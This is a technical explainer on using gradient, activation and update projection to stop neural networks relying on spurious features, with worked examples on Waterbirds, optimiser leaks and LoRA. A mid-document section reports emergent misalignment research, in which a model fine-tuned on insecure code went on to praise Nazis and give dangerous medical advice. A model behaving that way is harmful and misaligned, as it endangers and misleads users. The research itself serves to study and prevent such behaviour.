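# Projecting gradients away from a nuisance subspace to stop a network learning spurious features

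## What is a spurious feature, and what does it mean for a network to depend on one?

Gradient projection is a technique for controlling what a neural network learns. A network learns through many small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a gradient gives the direction of each change. Gradient projection removes the part of each change that lies in a chosen set of directions, so training cannot move the weights in those directions. It can be used to keep a network from depending on a spurious feature, which is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the situations that matter. The property that the task's designers want the network to use is called the core feature.

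The standard example is a bird classifier. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset called Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds appear in front of forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

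If every waterbird in the training images appeared over water and every landbird over land, without exception, a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background would both label every image correctly. The training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, depends only on the network's outputs for the training images. Both rules give the same outputs for those images, so they have the same loss, and adding more images of the same kind would not separate them. Which rule the network learns must therefore depend on something else, such as its architecture, its starting weights or the path that training takes.

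Average accuracy can hide a network's dependence on a spurious feature. Researchers therefore group examples by label and spurious feature, which gives four groups for Waterbirds, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones where the spurious feature didn't match the label, so it had evidently fitted those images without learning a rule that worked on new ones like them.

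Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained the same kind of network with and without the exceptions. Worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with them and 33.4% without them. A network that used only the background would score zero on the unusual groups, so even the network trained without the exceptions made some use of the bird.

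### Gradients, directions and projections

A layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and usually applies some simple nonlinear function to the result. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is a matrix of the same shape. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding weight rises. Gradient descent steps the other way:

W_new = W − η ∇L(W)

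where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes it *stochastic* gradient descent.

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. A layer with d units outputs d numbers, so each image becomes a point h in d-dimensional space. A direction is a vector u of length one, and the dot product u·h measures how far h extends along it. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. Researchers often assume that a concept such as "water in the background" occupies a direction or a small subspace. The nuisance subspace consists of the directions, in activations or in weights, that a researcher assumes carry the spurious feature.

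In a layer with only two units, suppose the horizontal axis represents the background, with water to the right and land to the left, and the vertical axis represents the bird, with waterbirds at the top. A gull over the sea is at the point (3, 2), and its orthogonal projection onto the horizontal axis is (3, 0). Nullspace projection subtracts this from the original point, leaving (0, 2), which is the bird without the background. For a larger subspace, let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The part of an activation vector h inside the subspace is UUᵀh, and nullspace projection leaves h − UUᵀh.

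The projection separates the background from the bird this cleanly only because the two axes are perpendicular and the nuisance direction is known exactly. If a researcher instead estimates the background direction as (0.8, 0.6), tilted about 37 degrees towards the bird, projecting it out turns (3, 2) into (0.12, −0.16). The single remaining coordinate is 0.6 times the background minus 0.8 times the bird, so the projection has removed some of the bird and kept some of the background.

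Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a layer with d dimensions, a random k-dimensional subspace contains on average only k/d of a gradient's squared length. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether concept subspaces contain more, using 12 linguistic concepts over the training of two small language models. It took gradients with respect to activations, not weights, and compared each concept's subspace with a control subspace built from randomly assigned labels. After the first few dozen steps, the concept's subspace contained more of the gradient than its control in about 90% of measurements on the larger model. The training signal therefore concentrates in concept subspaces, which gives a projection something to remove.

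### Encoding and reliance

A network *encodes* a feature if the feature can be read from its activations. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the activations. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it does not show that the network depends on that information. A network *relies* on a feature if changing the feature changes the output. To test whether the bird classifier relies on the background, one can keep the bird, swap the background and check whether the answer changes.

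A network can encode a feature without relying on it at all. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images with two halves. The top half held a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, the core feature, held something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. In training, each digit always appeared with the same class of bottom image. On test images that broke this pairing, the output followed the digit, and worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a logistic regression on the network's last-layer activations, fitted to data in which the halves were independent, recovered the bottom half with high accuracy. The core feature was harder to recover when the correlation was perfect and the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck, which is much harder to classify than a digit.

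Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in Waterbirds. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds scored 38.4% on its worst group, but about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could classify the birds well enough, but the original backgrounds overrode that ability. It had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which probably accounts for some of its ability to recognise birds. Their remedy, retraining only the last layer on balanced data, works only if the network already encodes both features. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) makes that condition explicit and attributes the benefit of such methods mainly to better group balance in the retraining data.

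A network can encode a spurious feature without depending on it, and this does no harm. For example, a classifier might encode the background of an image but not use it to classify. A probe that still finds the background after an intervention therefore does not show that the intervention failed. Encoding a feature without using it is not unusual, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

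What a probe can read and what the network uses can also differ from one part of the network to another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. The model keeps a separate activation vector for each patch of the image, plus a summary vector from which it produces its answer. In the final layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in those patches' activations from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered little from the same patches, but the swap flipped the answer. The model certainly relies on the count, since counting is its task, but it didn't use the copy in the final-layer object patches. A researcher who projects out whatever a probe reads best could therefore remove an unused copy and leave in place the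 one the model uses.

### Why training often favours the shortcut

The loss does not separate bird from background, yet networks often come to depend on the background. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) explains why for a small network and an artificial task. Each input is a string of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they agree, a rule known as exclusive-or, or XOR. Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a small fraction λ of examples, so a network can exploit it by putting weight on one coordinate.

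The shortcut's weight grows exponentially almost from the first step. The XOR weights can grow by a similar factor per step, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, so they fall behind. The loss in this model also produces large gradients on examples that the network gets wrong or barely right, and almost none on examples that it gets right by a wide margin. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify the majority of examples by a wide margin, the growth of the XOR weights stalls. Even with enough data to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut holds and 0% where it fails.

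The proof requires nearly perfect correlation, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as the input length d grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with a larger, fixed share of exceptions, the network did learn XOR later in training. Some neurons came to represent XOR, while others continued to represent the shortcut to the end.

Simplicity is one advantage a shortcut can have, and sheer strength is another. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, treated the core and spurious features as two perpendicular directions with strengths β_c and β_s. In their model the spurious feature takes over when

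β_c³ < β_s³ (2α − 1)

where α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At the 95% of Waterbirds, a spurious feature only about 4% stronger than the core feature meets the condition. At α = ½, where the spurious feature predicts nothing, the gradient along its direction is zero from the start. Gradient projection tries to impose by subtraction what balanced data would bring about unaided.

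Longer training may not equalise how much different features influence a network's output. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* and found that features shared by large clusters of training examples are learned faster and still have more influence on the output after training converges.

### The same problem in language models

Experiments on language models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that uses less memory and computation than training all the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix fixed and trains an addition to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an addition of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

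The second is emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original case, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This broad misbehaviour almost disappeared in an "educational" control, where the answers contained the same insecure code but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose.

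The parallel with the birds is loose, since the unwanted thing is now a trait of the model rather than a property of the input. But the training examples are ambiguous in the same way, because they fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious". The control suggests that the two are separable, because *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational data still write insecure code at similar rates. There is also some reason to look for the trait in a subspace. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" direction in a model's activations that increased misbehaviour when they added it and suppressed it when they subtracted it.

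Both the effect and the control are less clear-cut than this suggests. Dubiński and colleagues found that 7.1% of answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, were misaligned after training on the educational data, when they worded the test prompts like the training prompts. One replication attempt, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

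### Three operations and one question

Suppose a researcher has found a subspace that seems to encode the background. They can do three different things with it, which are easy to confuse because all three can use the same geometry.

Gradient projection changes the weight updates but not the forward pass, in which the network turns an image into an answer, so information about the background still passes through the network. Activation projection removes the subspace from a layer's activations during the forward pass, so later layers never receive that component and no gradient flows back through it. Concept erasure alters an already learned representation so that a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer recover the concept.

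None of these operations changes the training images, so the background still predicts the label and a network that uses it still achieves a low loss. Under gradient projection, any weights that already respond to the background also keep their values along the blocked directions. Training may then encode the feature in directions the projection does not cover, which is called re-encoding. The central question about the method is therefore whether blocking a subspace stops the network from depending on the feature.

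## What does projecting a gradient do to a layer's weights?

In a linear layer, with input x and output y = Wx, the gradient has a simple form. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss and supplies each layer with an error signal δ. This vector has one entry per output, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that output rose. The weight in row i and column j carries input j to output i, so the loss changes with that weight at the rate δᵢxⱼ. For the whole matrix, the gradient is

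G = δxᵀ

which is the outer product of the error signal and the input. For a batch of n examples the contributions add up:

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ

Every row of G is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs, and every column is a weighted sum of the error signals. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) used the row property in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* to train a network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. They showed that the property also holds for convolutional layers, where the inputs are flattened image patches.

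In the earlier example, the gull over the sea is at the point (3, 2), where the first coordinate represents the background and the second the bird. If the next layer has two outputs and receives the error signal (−1, 0.5), its gradient has the rows (−3, −2) and (1.5, 1). The first column contains the changes to the weights that multiply the background coordinate, and the first row contains the changes to the weights that feed the first output.

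### What each projection keeps fixed

*Right projection* replaces G with G(I − VVᵀ), where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace of the input space. If V is the background axis, the gradient's first column becomes zero, leaving the rows (0, −2) and (0, 1). Any vector v in the subspace satisfies (I − VVᵀ)v = 0, so no step changes Wv. The layer's response to a pure background input therefore stays as it was when training began. A real image also has a component outside the subspace, and training can still change the layer's response to that component.

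*Left projection* replaces G with (I − UUᵀ)G, where U spans a set of output directions. If U is the first output, G's rows become (0, 0) and (1.5, 1). UᵀW never changes, so for any given input the layer writes the same amount along U as it did at the start. This is useful when later layers read an unwanted trait from a known direction and the aim is to keep this layer from writing more of it, whatever the prompt.

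A much narrower option subtracts (uᵀGv)uvᵀ, for one output direction u and one input direction v. In the example, only the top-left entry becomes zero, giving (0, −2) and (1.5, 1). This rank-one projection holds only uᵀWv constant, which is the layer's output along u per unit of input along v. The layer can still learn to map v to other output directions, or other inputs to u. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in its fine-tuning method, GRASP, with one pair of directions for each weight matrix, taken from an earlier unprotected fine-tune.

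At the other extreme, *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided projection, (I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ), where ΔW is a change to the weights. It keeps only the part of the change that neither reads from V nor writes to U. In the gull example, only the 1 at the bottom right remains.

The table compares the four for one direction on each side of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights.

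| Projection | What it subtracts from G | What stays fixed | Dimensions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Gvvᵀ | Wv, the response to input v | 4,096 |
| Left | uuᵀG | uᵀW, what the layer writes along u | 4,096 |
| Two-sided | all but (I − uuᵀ)G(I − vvᵀ) | both Wv and uᵀW | 8,191 |
| Rank-one | (uᵀGv)uvᵀ | the number uᵀWv | 1 |

These guarantees concern one layer's response to its own input. In *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) show that the whole network's outputs on an old task stay identical if the weight change at every layer maps all of that layer's inputs from the task to zero. The first layer receives the same raw data as before, so under this condition its outputs do not change. The second layer then also receives the same inputs as before, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

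This argument does not hold for a nuisance subspace, because an image's activations lie only partly inside it. Earlier layers can change their outputs, including how much of the background falls inside the subspace. The network's response to backgrounds may therefore change even though this layer's response to V does not.

### The closest update that satisfies a constraint

All of these formulas are cases of a single one. Suppose training proposes an update g, written as one long vector, and certain quantities must not change. Let J be the matrix with one row per quantity, each row giving the rates at which that quantity changes with the weights. An update d then leaves the quantities alone, at least to first order, if Jd = 0. The task is to find the permitted update closest to the proposed one:

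minimise ½‖d − g‖² subject to Jd = 0

The standard method introduces one multiplier per constraint, collected in a vector λ, and looks for a stationary point of ½‖d − g‖² + λᵀJd. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives d = g − Jᵀλ. Substituting this into the constraint gives JJᵀλ = Jg, so λ = (JJᵀ)⁻¹Jg and

d = (I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J)g

The rightmost product, Jg, is the amount by which the proposed update would change the protected quantities. The inverse corrects for rows of J that are not orthogonal or do not have length one, and Jᵀ turns the result back into a change in the weights, which the formula subtracts. If some constraints repeat others, JJᵀ has no inverse, so a pseudoinverse replaces it, as in the version of this theorem in *Geometry-Aware Neural Optimizer for Shape Optimization and Inversion* (2026).

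For the number uᵀWv, the single row of J is the matrix uvᵀ written out as a vector. This vector has norm 1, so JJᵀ = 1 and the formula reduces to subtracting (uᵀGv)uvᵀ from G. GRASP applies one constraint of this kind to each weight matrix. Different matrices share no weights, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues can apply each constraint separately. Fixing the whole vector Wv instead gives one constraint per output, and the same formula still gives the correct projection.

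A small enough step against the projected gradient d still lowers the loss, because the dot product of d with the original gradient g equals ‖d‖², which is positive unless the projection has removed the gradient entirely. Training therefore continues to fit the same data, using whatever weight changes the projection still allows. The projection also never makes the gradient larger. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this for a right projection in reinforcement learning.

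### A worked example: freezing is not removing

Consider a layer with a single output that predicts a label y from a core feature c and a spurious feature s:

ŷ = w_c c + w_s s

All three variables have mean zero and variance one, the two features have correlation 0.5, and the best coefficients for the training data are 0.6 and 0.4. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the gradient has two components:

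∂L/∂w_c = (w_c − 0.6) + 0.5(w_s − 0.4)

∂L/∂w_s = 0.5(w_c − 0.6) + (w_s − 0.4)

Ordinary gradient descent brings both components of the gradient to zero and ends at weights of (0.6, 0.4). Projecting out the spurious axis sets the second component to zero at every step, so only the core weight, w_c, can change. From zero weights and with a learning rate of 0.5, w_c goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and converges to 0.8. It ends above 0.6 because the features overlap, which lets the core feature carry half of the 0.4 that the spurious feature would have carried.

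With the final weights, (0.8, 0), the layer's output does not depend on the spurious feature. But the blocked component of the gradient at that point is −0.3, so raising w_s would still lower the loss. If training continued from there without the projection, the weights would move to (0.6, 0.4).

Now suppose the spurious weight is already 0.4 when training starts. The projection keeps it at 0.4, and the first equation then balances at w_c = 0.6. The weights end at (0.6, 0.4), as they would have without the projection, so the method has not reduced the dependence on the spurious feature.

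To see how much this increases the error, suppose that after training the spurious feature becomes independent of both the core feature and the label, while the core feature predicts the label as well as before. The table gives the mean squared error before and after this change. Always guessing zero would give an error of 1.

| Direction projected out | Starting weights | Final weights | Error in training | Error once the correlation breaks |
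|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Spurious axis | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Spurious axis | (0, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Tilted 30° towards the core axis | (0, 0) | (0.52, −0.30) | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Tilted 30° the other way | (0, 0) | (0.63, 0.36) | 0.24 | 0.52 |

The last two rows show the effect of blocking the wrong direction. Blocking (0.5, 0.87) instead of (0, 1) holds the sum 0.5w_c + 0.87w_s at zero. The core weight can then grow only if the spurious weight becomes negative, so the layer ends up using the spurious feature in reverse. Blocking (−0.5, 0.87) makes the spurious weight grow with the core weight. It reaches 0.36, nearly as high as with no projection. Smaller mistakes matter much less here. When the direction is off by 10 degrees, the spurious weight ends near −0.14 or 0.13, depending on which way it is off. In both cases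 the error once the correlation breaks is 0.38, compared with 0.36 for the exact direction.

One of the two 30-degree mistakes raises the training error to 0.79, which is easy to notice. The other leaves it at 0.24 because the projection blocks almost nothing the shortcut uses. So when the shortcut helps on the training data, an unchanged training loss is no evidence that the projection worked.

Freezing is a problem when a classifier already relies on backgrounds, because it preserves that reliance. One remedy is to replace W with W(I − VVᵀ) once before training and project the gradients from then on. In the example, this sets the spurious weight to zero and leads to (0.8, 0). Freezing may be desirable when a language model is about to pick up a bad trait from fine-tuning data. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues designed GRASP to freeze because the pretrained model may use the same direction for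 legitimate parts of the task.

### Activation projection changes the error signal as well

Activation projection removes the spurious component before it reaches the layer, so the prediction is w_c c, and neither it nor the error computed from it depends on w_s. The core weight therefore goes to 0.8 from any starting point, including the one from which gradient projection stopped at 0.6. Gradient projection stopped lower because the old spurious weight still accounted for part of the label, which left less for the core weight to fit.

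However, the spurious weight stays at 0.4. Its input is now always zero, so it receives no gradient and has no effect. Removing the activation projection after training leaves the layer with weights (0.8, 0.4) and an error of 0.52 once the correlation breaks. If the weights start at zero, both operations give (0.8, 0).

In a deeper network, projecting a layer's weight gradient and projecting its activations have different effects even from a fresh start. A layer passes the signal Wᵀδ back to the layers before it. Projecting the weight gradient does not change this signal, so earlier layers are still trained to encode the background wherever that reduces the loss. Projecting the activations also removes the subspace from the backward signal, but it does not always remove the information. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026)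 trained networks on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions to the correlation between bird type and background. They found that projecting out a concept can leave traces in how activations vary together, which a decoder that uses products of activations can recover.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that projecting a persona direction out of the weight gradient had no effect in its experiments, unlike projecting it out of the activations. The paper attributes this difference to gradient projection constraining only the update.

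### How the optimiser can undo the projection

So far each step has been a fixed multiple of the gradient, as in plain gradient descent. Most training uses an optimiser that processes the gradient before updating the weights, and this processing can put back some of what the projection removed.

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones. If the same subspace has been removed from every gradient since training began, the average has no component in that subspace. If projection begins partway through training, the average still contains old, unprojected gradients. With the common momentum coefficient of 0.9, the leftover component shrinks by 10% at each step, and over all later steps it moves the weights nine times as far as a single step at its initial size would. Clearing the running average when projection begins, or whenever the subspace changes, avoids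 this.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each coordinate of the averaged gradient by that coordinate's typical recent size. Suppose the blocked direction for two weights is (0.6, 0.8) and the projected gradient is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to it. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size and gets (1, −1). The component along the blocked direction is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, about 14% of the step's length. This component appears even though no old gradient is involved, because Adam rescales the two coordinates by different amounts.

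*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives a bound on this leak that is proportional to how unevenly Adam scales the coordinates. The leak disappears if the scaling is uniform. It also disappears if the blocked direction is a single coordinate, as in the two-feature example, because a weight whose gradient is always zero never moves. Directions found in a real network will rarely line up with single weights.

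Changing the optimiser can also preserve the projection. *Subspace Networks* (2025) modifies AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay, so that all weights in a row share one scaling factor. If every row lacks a component along an input direction, rescaling whole rows cannot create one, so a right projection stays intact. By the same reasoning, a left projection would need one factor per column.

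Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, ten thousand steps shrink a weight by about 10%, so a frozen spurious weight of 0.4 would fall to 0.36. This helps if the dependence is unwanted, but it also erodes anything useful that the pretrained model stores along the same direction, which the method is meant to leave unchanged.

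### LoRA's two factors

LoRA introduces a leak of its own, even with plain gradient descent. The addition it trains is sBA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and s is a constant. The gradients for the factors are sGAᵀ for B and sBᵀG for A, where G is still the gradient for the full matrix. Multiplying out one step on both factors, as *Balanced LoRA* (2026) does, shows that the product BA changes by

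−ηs(GAᵀA + BBᵀG) + η²s²GAᵀBᵀG

In LoRA, the gradient reaches the weights only after multiplication by AᵀA on the right or BBᵀ on the left. Even if a right projection has made Gv zero, the change in the layer's response to v still contains GAᵀAv. AᵀA generally turns v into a mixture of input directions, and the projection does not cover most of them. This effect is easiest to see when A stays fixed and only B is trained. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) shows that LoRA then amounts to multiplying every full gradient on the right by a fixed matrix proportional to AᵀA.

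Left projection works better because B normally starts at zero. Under plain gradient descent, every change to B is a multiple of GAᵀ, so if uᵀG is always zero, uᵀB stays at zero and the addition contributes nothing to the output along u. A right projection can be just as exact if v is first removed from the random starting values of A, so that Av starts at zero and stays there. Neither argument applies to GRASP's rank-one constraint, because uᵀGv can be zero when neither uᵀG nor Gv is.

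To protect uᵀBAv itself, one can apply the general formula to the factors, recomputing J at each step because the rates of change now depend on the current A and B. This is correct only to first order, since the η² term remains, and Adam adds its own distortion. OPLoRA, as Chavan and colleagues describe it, avoids these problems by placing fixed projections around the product, so that the addition is (I − UUᵀ)BA(I − VVᵀ). Whatever the optimiser does to A and B, the addition then maps inputs in the span of V to zero and has no output component in the span of U.

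### Projecting the update instead

The general remedy is to project the step after the optimiser computes it. Wang and colleagues did this with Adam in 2021, and it works because only the projected step changes the weights. If the step includes weight decay, the projection covers that too.

Chavan and colleagues measured the difference by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 60 Adam steps on eight simple sentence completions, such as one about the capital of France. Their two-sided projection protected the strongest 99% of directions on each side of every matrix. All versions learned the eight examples, so the comparison depends on how much of the weight change fell in protected directions and how much the loss rose on unrelated sentences.

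Without projection, 98% of the change in the weights fell in protected directions, and the loss on the unrelated sentences rose by 13.0. Projecting the gradient cut the rise in loss to 0.72, but 69% of the change still fell in protected directions. When the update was projected instead, none of the change fell in protected directions, and the loss rose by only 0.13.

Another version projected both the gradient and the update. It also had no leak, but the loss rose by 3.28, probably because of Adam's rescaling. Adam divides gradients by their typical size, so it produces a step of normal length even if a projection has removed nearly all of the gradient. When only the update is projected, Adam scales the step using the full gradient, so the part that survives the projection stays small.

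The 69% figure does not apply to a method like GRASP. Protecting 99% of directions on both sides of a square matrix leaves only about 0.01% of the weight space open, so almost any distortion falls in the protected part. GRASP blocks one dimension among millions, so the same distortion would mostly fall in the open part.

An exact constraint does not guarantee better behaviour either. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran matched experiments in which they fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B to label sentiment with codes. At each step they removed any component that, to first order, would raise the loss on a sample of old examples. When they projected the gradient before Adam, the model kept 97.8% of the old answers. When they projected the update after Adam, which makes the constraint exact, it kept 7.1%, hardly more than the 5.4% it kept with no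 protection. Separate constraints for different kinds of old behaviour narrowed the gap to 96.7% against 70.7%.

In an earlier set of runs, Ma and colleagues checked 8,192 projected updates and found that all of them met their constraints within tolerance, but their Mistral models kept only about 4% of the old answers. Their constraint is weaker than a fixed subspace because it controls only the estimated change in one loss. Old behaviour can still deteriorate because of the loss's curvature or on examples outside the sample. Projecting the gradient before Adam also changes Adam's running averages, which affect every later step. This may be why the order of projection and Adam mattered so much.

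Projecting the update is therefore the right choice when the constraint has to hold, especially if the constraint covers much of the weight space or the optimiser already holds state from earlier steps. If a method blocks only a few directions and projects from the first step, projecting the gradient may be good enough, but that needs checking on the trained weights.

### Measuring the leak in GRASP

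GRASP projects the gradient and then applies AdamW to LoRA's factors, so both kinds of leak are possible. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this enforces their constraint only approximately under AdamW, and they measured how far the trained weights depart from it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on bad medical advice for one epoch, with and without the projection. LoRA modified seven matrices in each of 28 layers, which makes 196 sites. At each site they computed the alignment between the total weight change ΔW and the blocked direction:

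ρ = |uᵀΔWv| / ‖ΔW‖

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An alignment of 1 means the change lies entirely along uvᵀ, and 0 means the constraint held exactly.

| | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.976 |
| With projection | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.061 |

The squared alignment gives the share of the change that lies along the blocked direction. At the mean alignments, this share falls from about 52% to about 0.02%. The remaining alignment is larger than the roughly 0.001 expected from a random change to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, so there is a real leak, but it is small at every site.

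Part of the drop comes from how the comparison was set up. The blocked directions are the leading directions of the unprojected run's own weight change, so that run was bound to score high, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note. A second unprojected run with a different random seed would have been a fairer baseline. Their explanation of the leak is also incomplete. They attribute it to running averages accumulated before projection began, but GRASP projects from the first step of a fresh run, and Adam's uneven scaling causes a leak even then.

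The low scores with projection do not depend on that baseline, and they show that AdamW and LoRA left uᵀWv close to its original value in this model. Even when the alignment is near zero, the weights could still change along a slightly different pair of directions, and the network could learn the same trait through them.

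## How is the subspace found?

The calculations so far assumed that the nuisance direction was known, but in practice a researcher has to estimate it. In the two-feature example, an error of 30 degrees removed most of the benefit. Most estimators use activations from examples labeled with the spurious feature, such as "water" or "land". GRASP doesn't need these labels because it takes its directions from the weight changes of an ordinary fine-tune.

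### Difference of means

The simplest estimate is the average activation on images with water minus the average on images with land:

d = mean(h | water) − mean(h | land)

Dividing d, the difference between a layer's average inputs on water and land images, by its length gives a unit vector to project out. In a linear layer with weights W, the average outputs on water and land images differ by exactly Wd. Projecting d out of the weight gradient from the right keeps Wd constant, so training this layer cannot widen the gap, although earlier layers can still change d.

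The difficulty is that the spurious feature comes with the core one. Suppose every image has a background coordinate, +1 for water and −1 for land, and a bird coordinate, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Each value is equally common, and the two coordinates agree in 95% of images. The average bird coordinate is then 0.9 over water and −0.9 over land, so d = (2, 1.8), which lies 42 degrees from the background axis. Projecting it out leaves a single coordinate, proportional to

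bird − 0.9 × background

In the training data this coordinate is uncorrelated with the background, but it still contains the background with its sign reversed. A waterbird scores 0.1 over water and 1.9 over land, so the usual combinations, waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, are the hardest to tell apart.

To correct this, the researcher can hold the bird fixed by computing the difference of means between backgrounds separately for waterbirds and landbirds, then averaging the two. This gives (2, 0), as do pairs of images with the same bird on two backgrounds. Both methods need examples of the unusual combinations, and in Waterbirds the average for waterbirds on land would come from 56 training images. If the correlation has no exceptions, the difference of means for the background is identical to the one for the bird, and no calculation on the training images can separate them.

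### Detecting a feature and tracing its effect

A linear probe scores an activation h as wᵀh + b, and its weight vector w is another candidate direction. Fel and colleagues list probes and differences of means as alternative ways to score how strongly a concept is present. However, w and the difference of means d are not interchangeable for projection, because w best predicts the feature, while d is the direction in which the average activation changes with it.

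Correlated noise is enough to separate them. Let s be the background, +1 or −1, and let n be normally distributed noise with variance 1 that affects two units equally:

h₁ = s + n

h₂ = n

Only the first unit responds to the background, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The best probe has w = (1, −1), because h₁ − h₂ recovers s exactly. The second unit carries no information about the background on its own, but the probe gives it as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the noise.

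Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that decoders often give weight to sources with no relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise. The usual correction, due to Haufe and colleagues, is to multiply the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* writes this as a = Σw. In the example, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Σw = (1, 0), which is the direction along which the activations change.

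If a researcher projects out w instead, both units become s/2 + n, and a linear classifier still identifies the background 69% of the time. The same mistake weakens gradient projection. If weight changes are blocked along (1, −1), the next layer can still change its weights along (1, 1) and learn to output s + 2n. Blocking changes along (1, 0) prevents this because the layer can then adjust only its weight on the second unit, which contains only noise.

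A probe can also put weight on the core feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly. Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and requires only that the core feature also separates the examples closest to the boundary.

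For example, in a set of four images, let the first coordinate represent the background and the second the bird. The two water images are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the two land images are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The background coordinate alone classifies them all with a margin of 1. The max-margin probe points along (1, 1), weighting bird and background equally, and has a margin of 1.41 when scaled to length one. The difference of means is (4, 0), which lies along the background axis because both kinds of bird are equally common over water and land.

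Projecting out the tilted probe direction makes the bird coordinate depend on the background, an effect Kumar and colleagues call mixing. The landbird at (3, −1) moves to (2, −2), and the one at (−1, −1) moves to (0, 0). A classifier that used only the bird coordinate gave both the same score before the projection, but now gives them different scores because their backgrounds differ.

### Iterative nullspace projection

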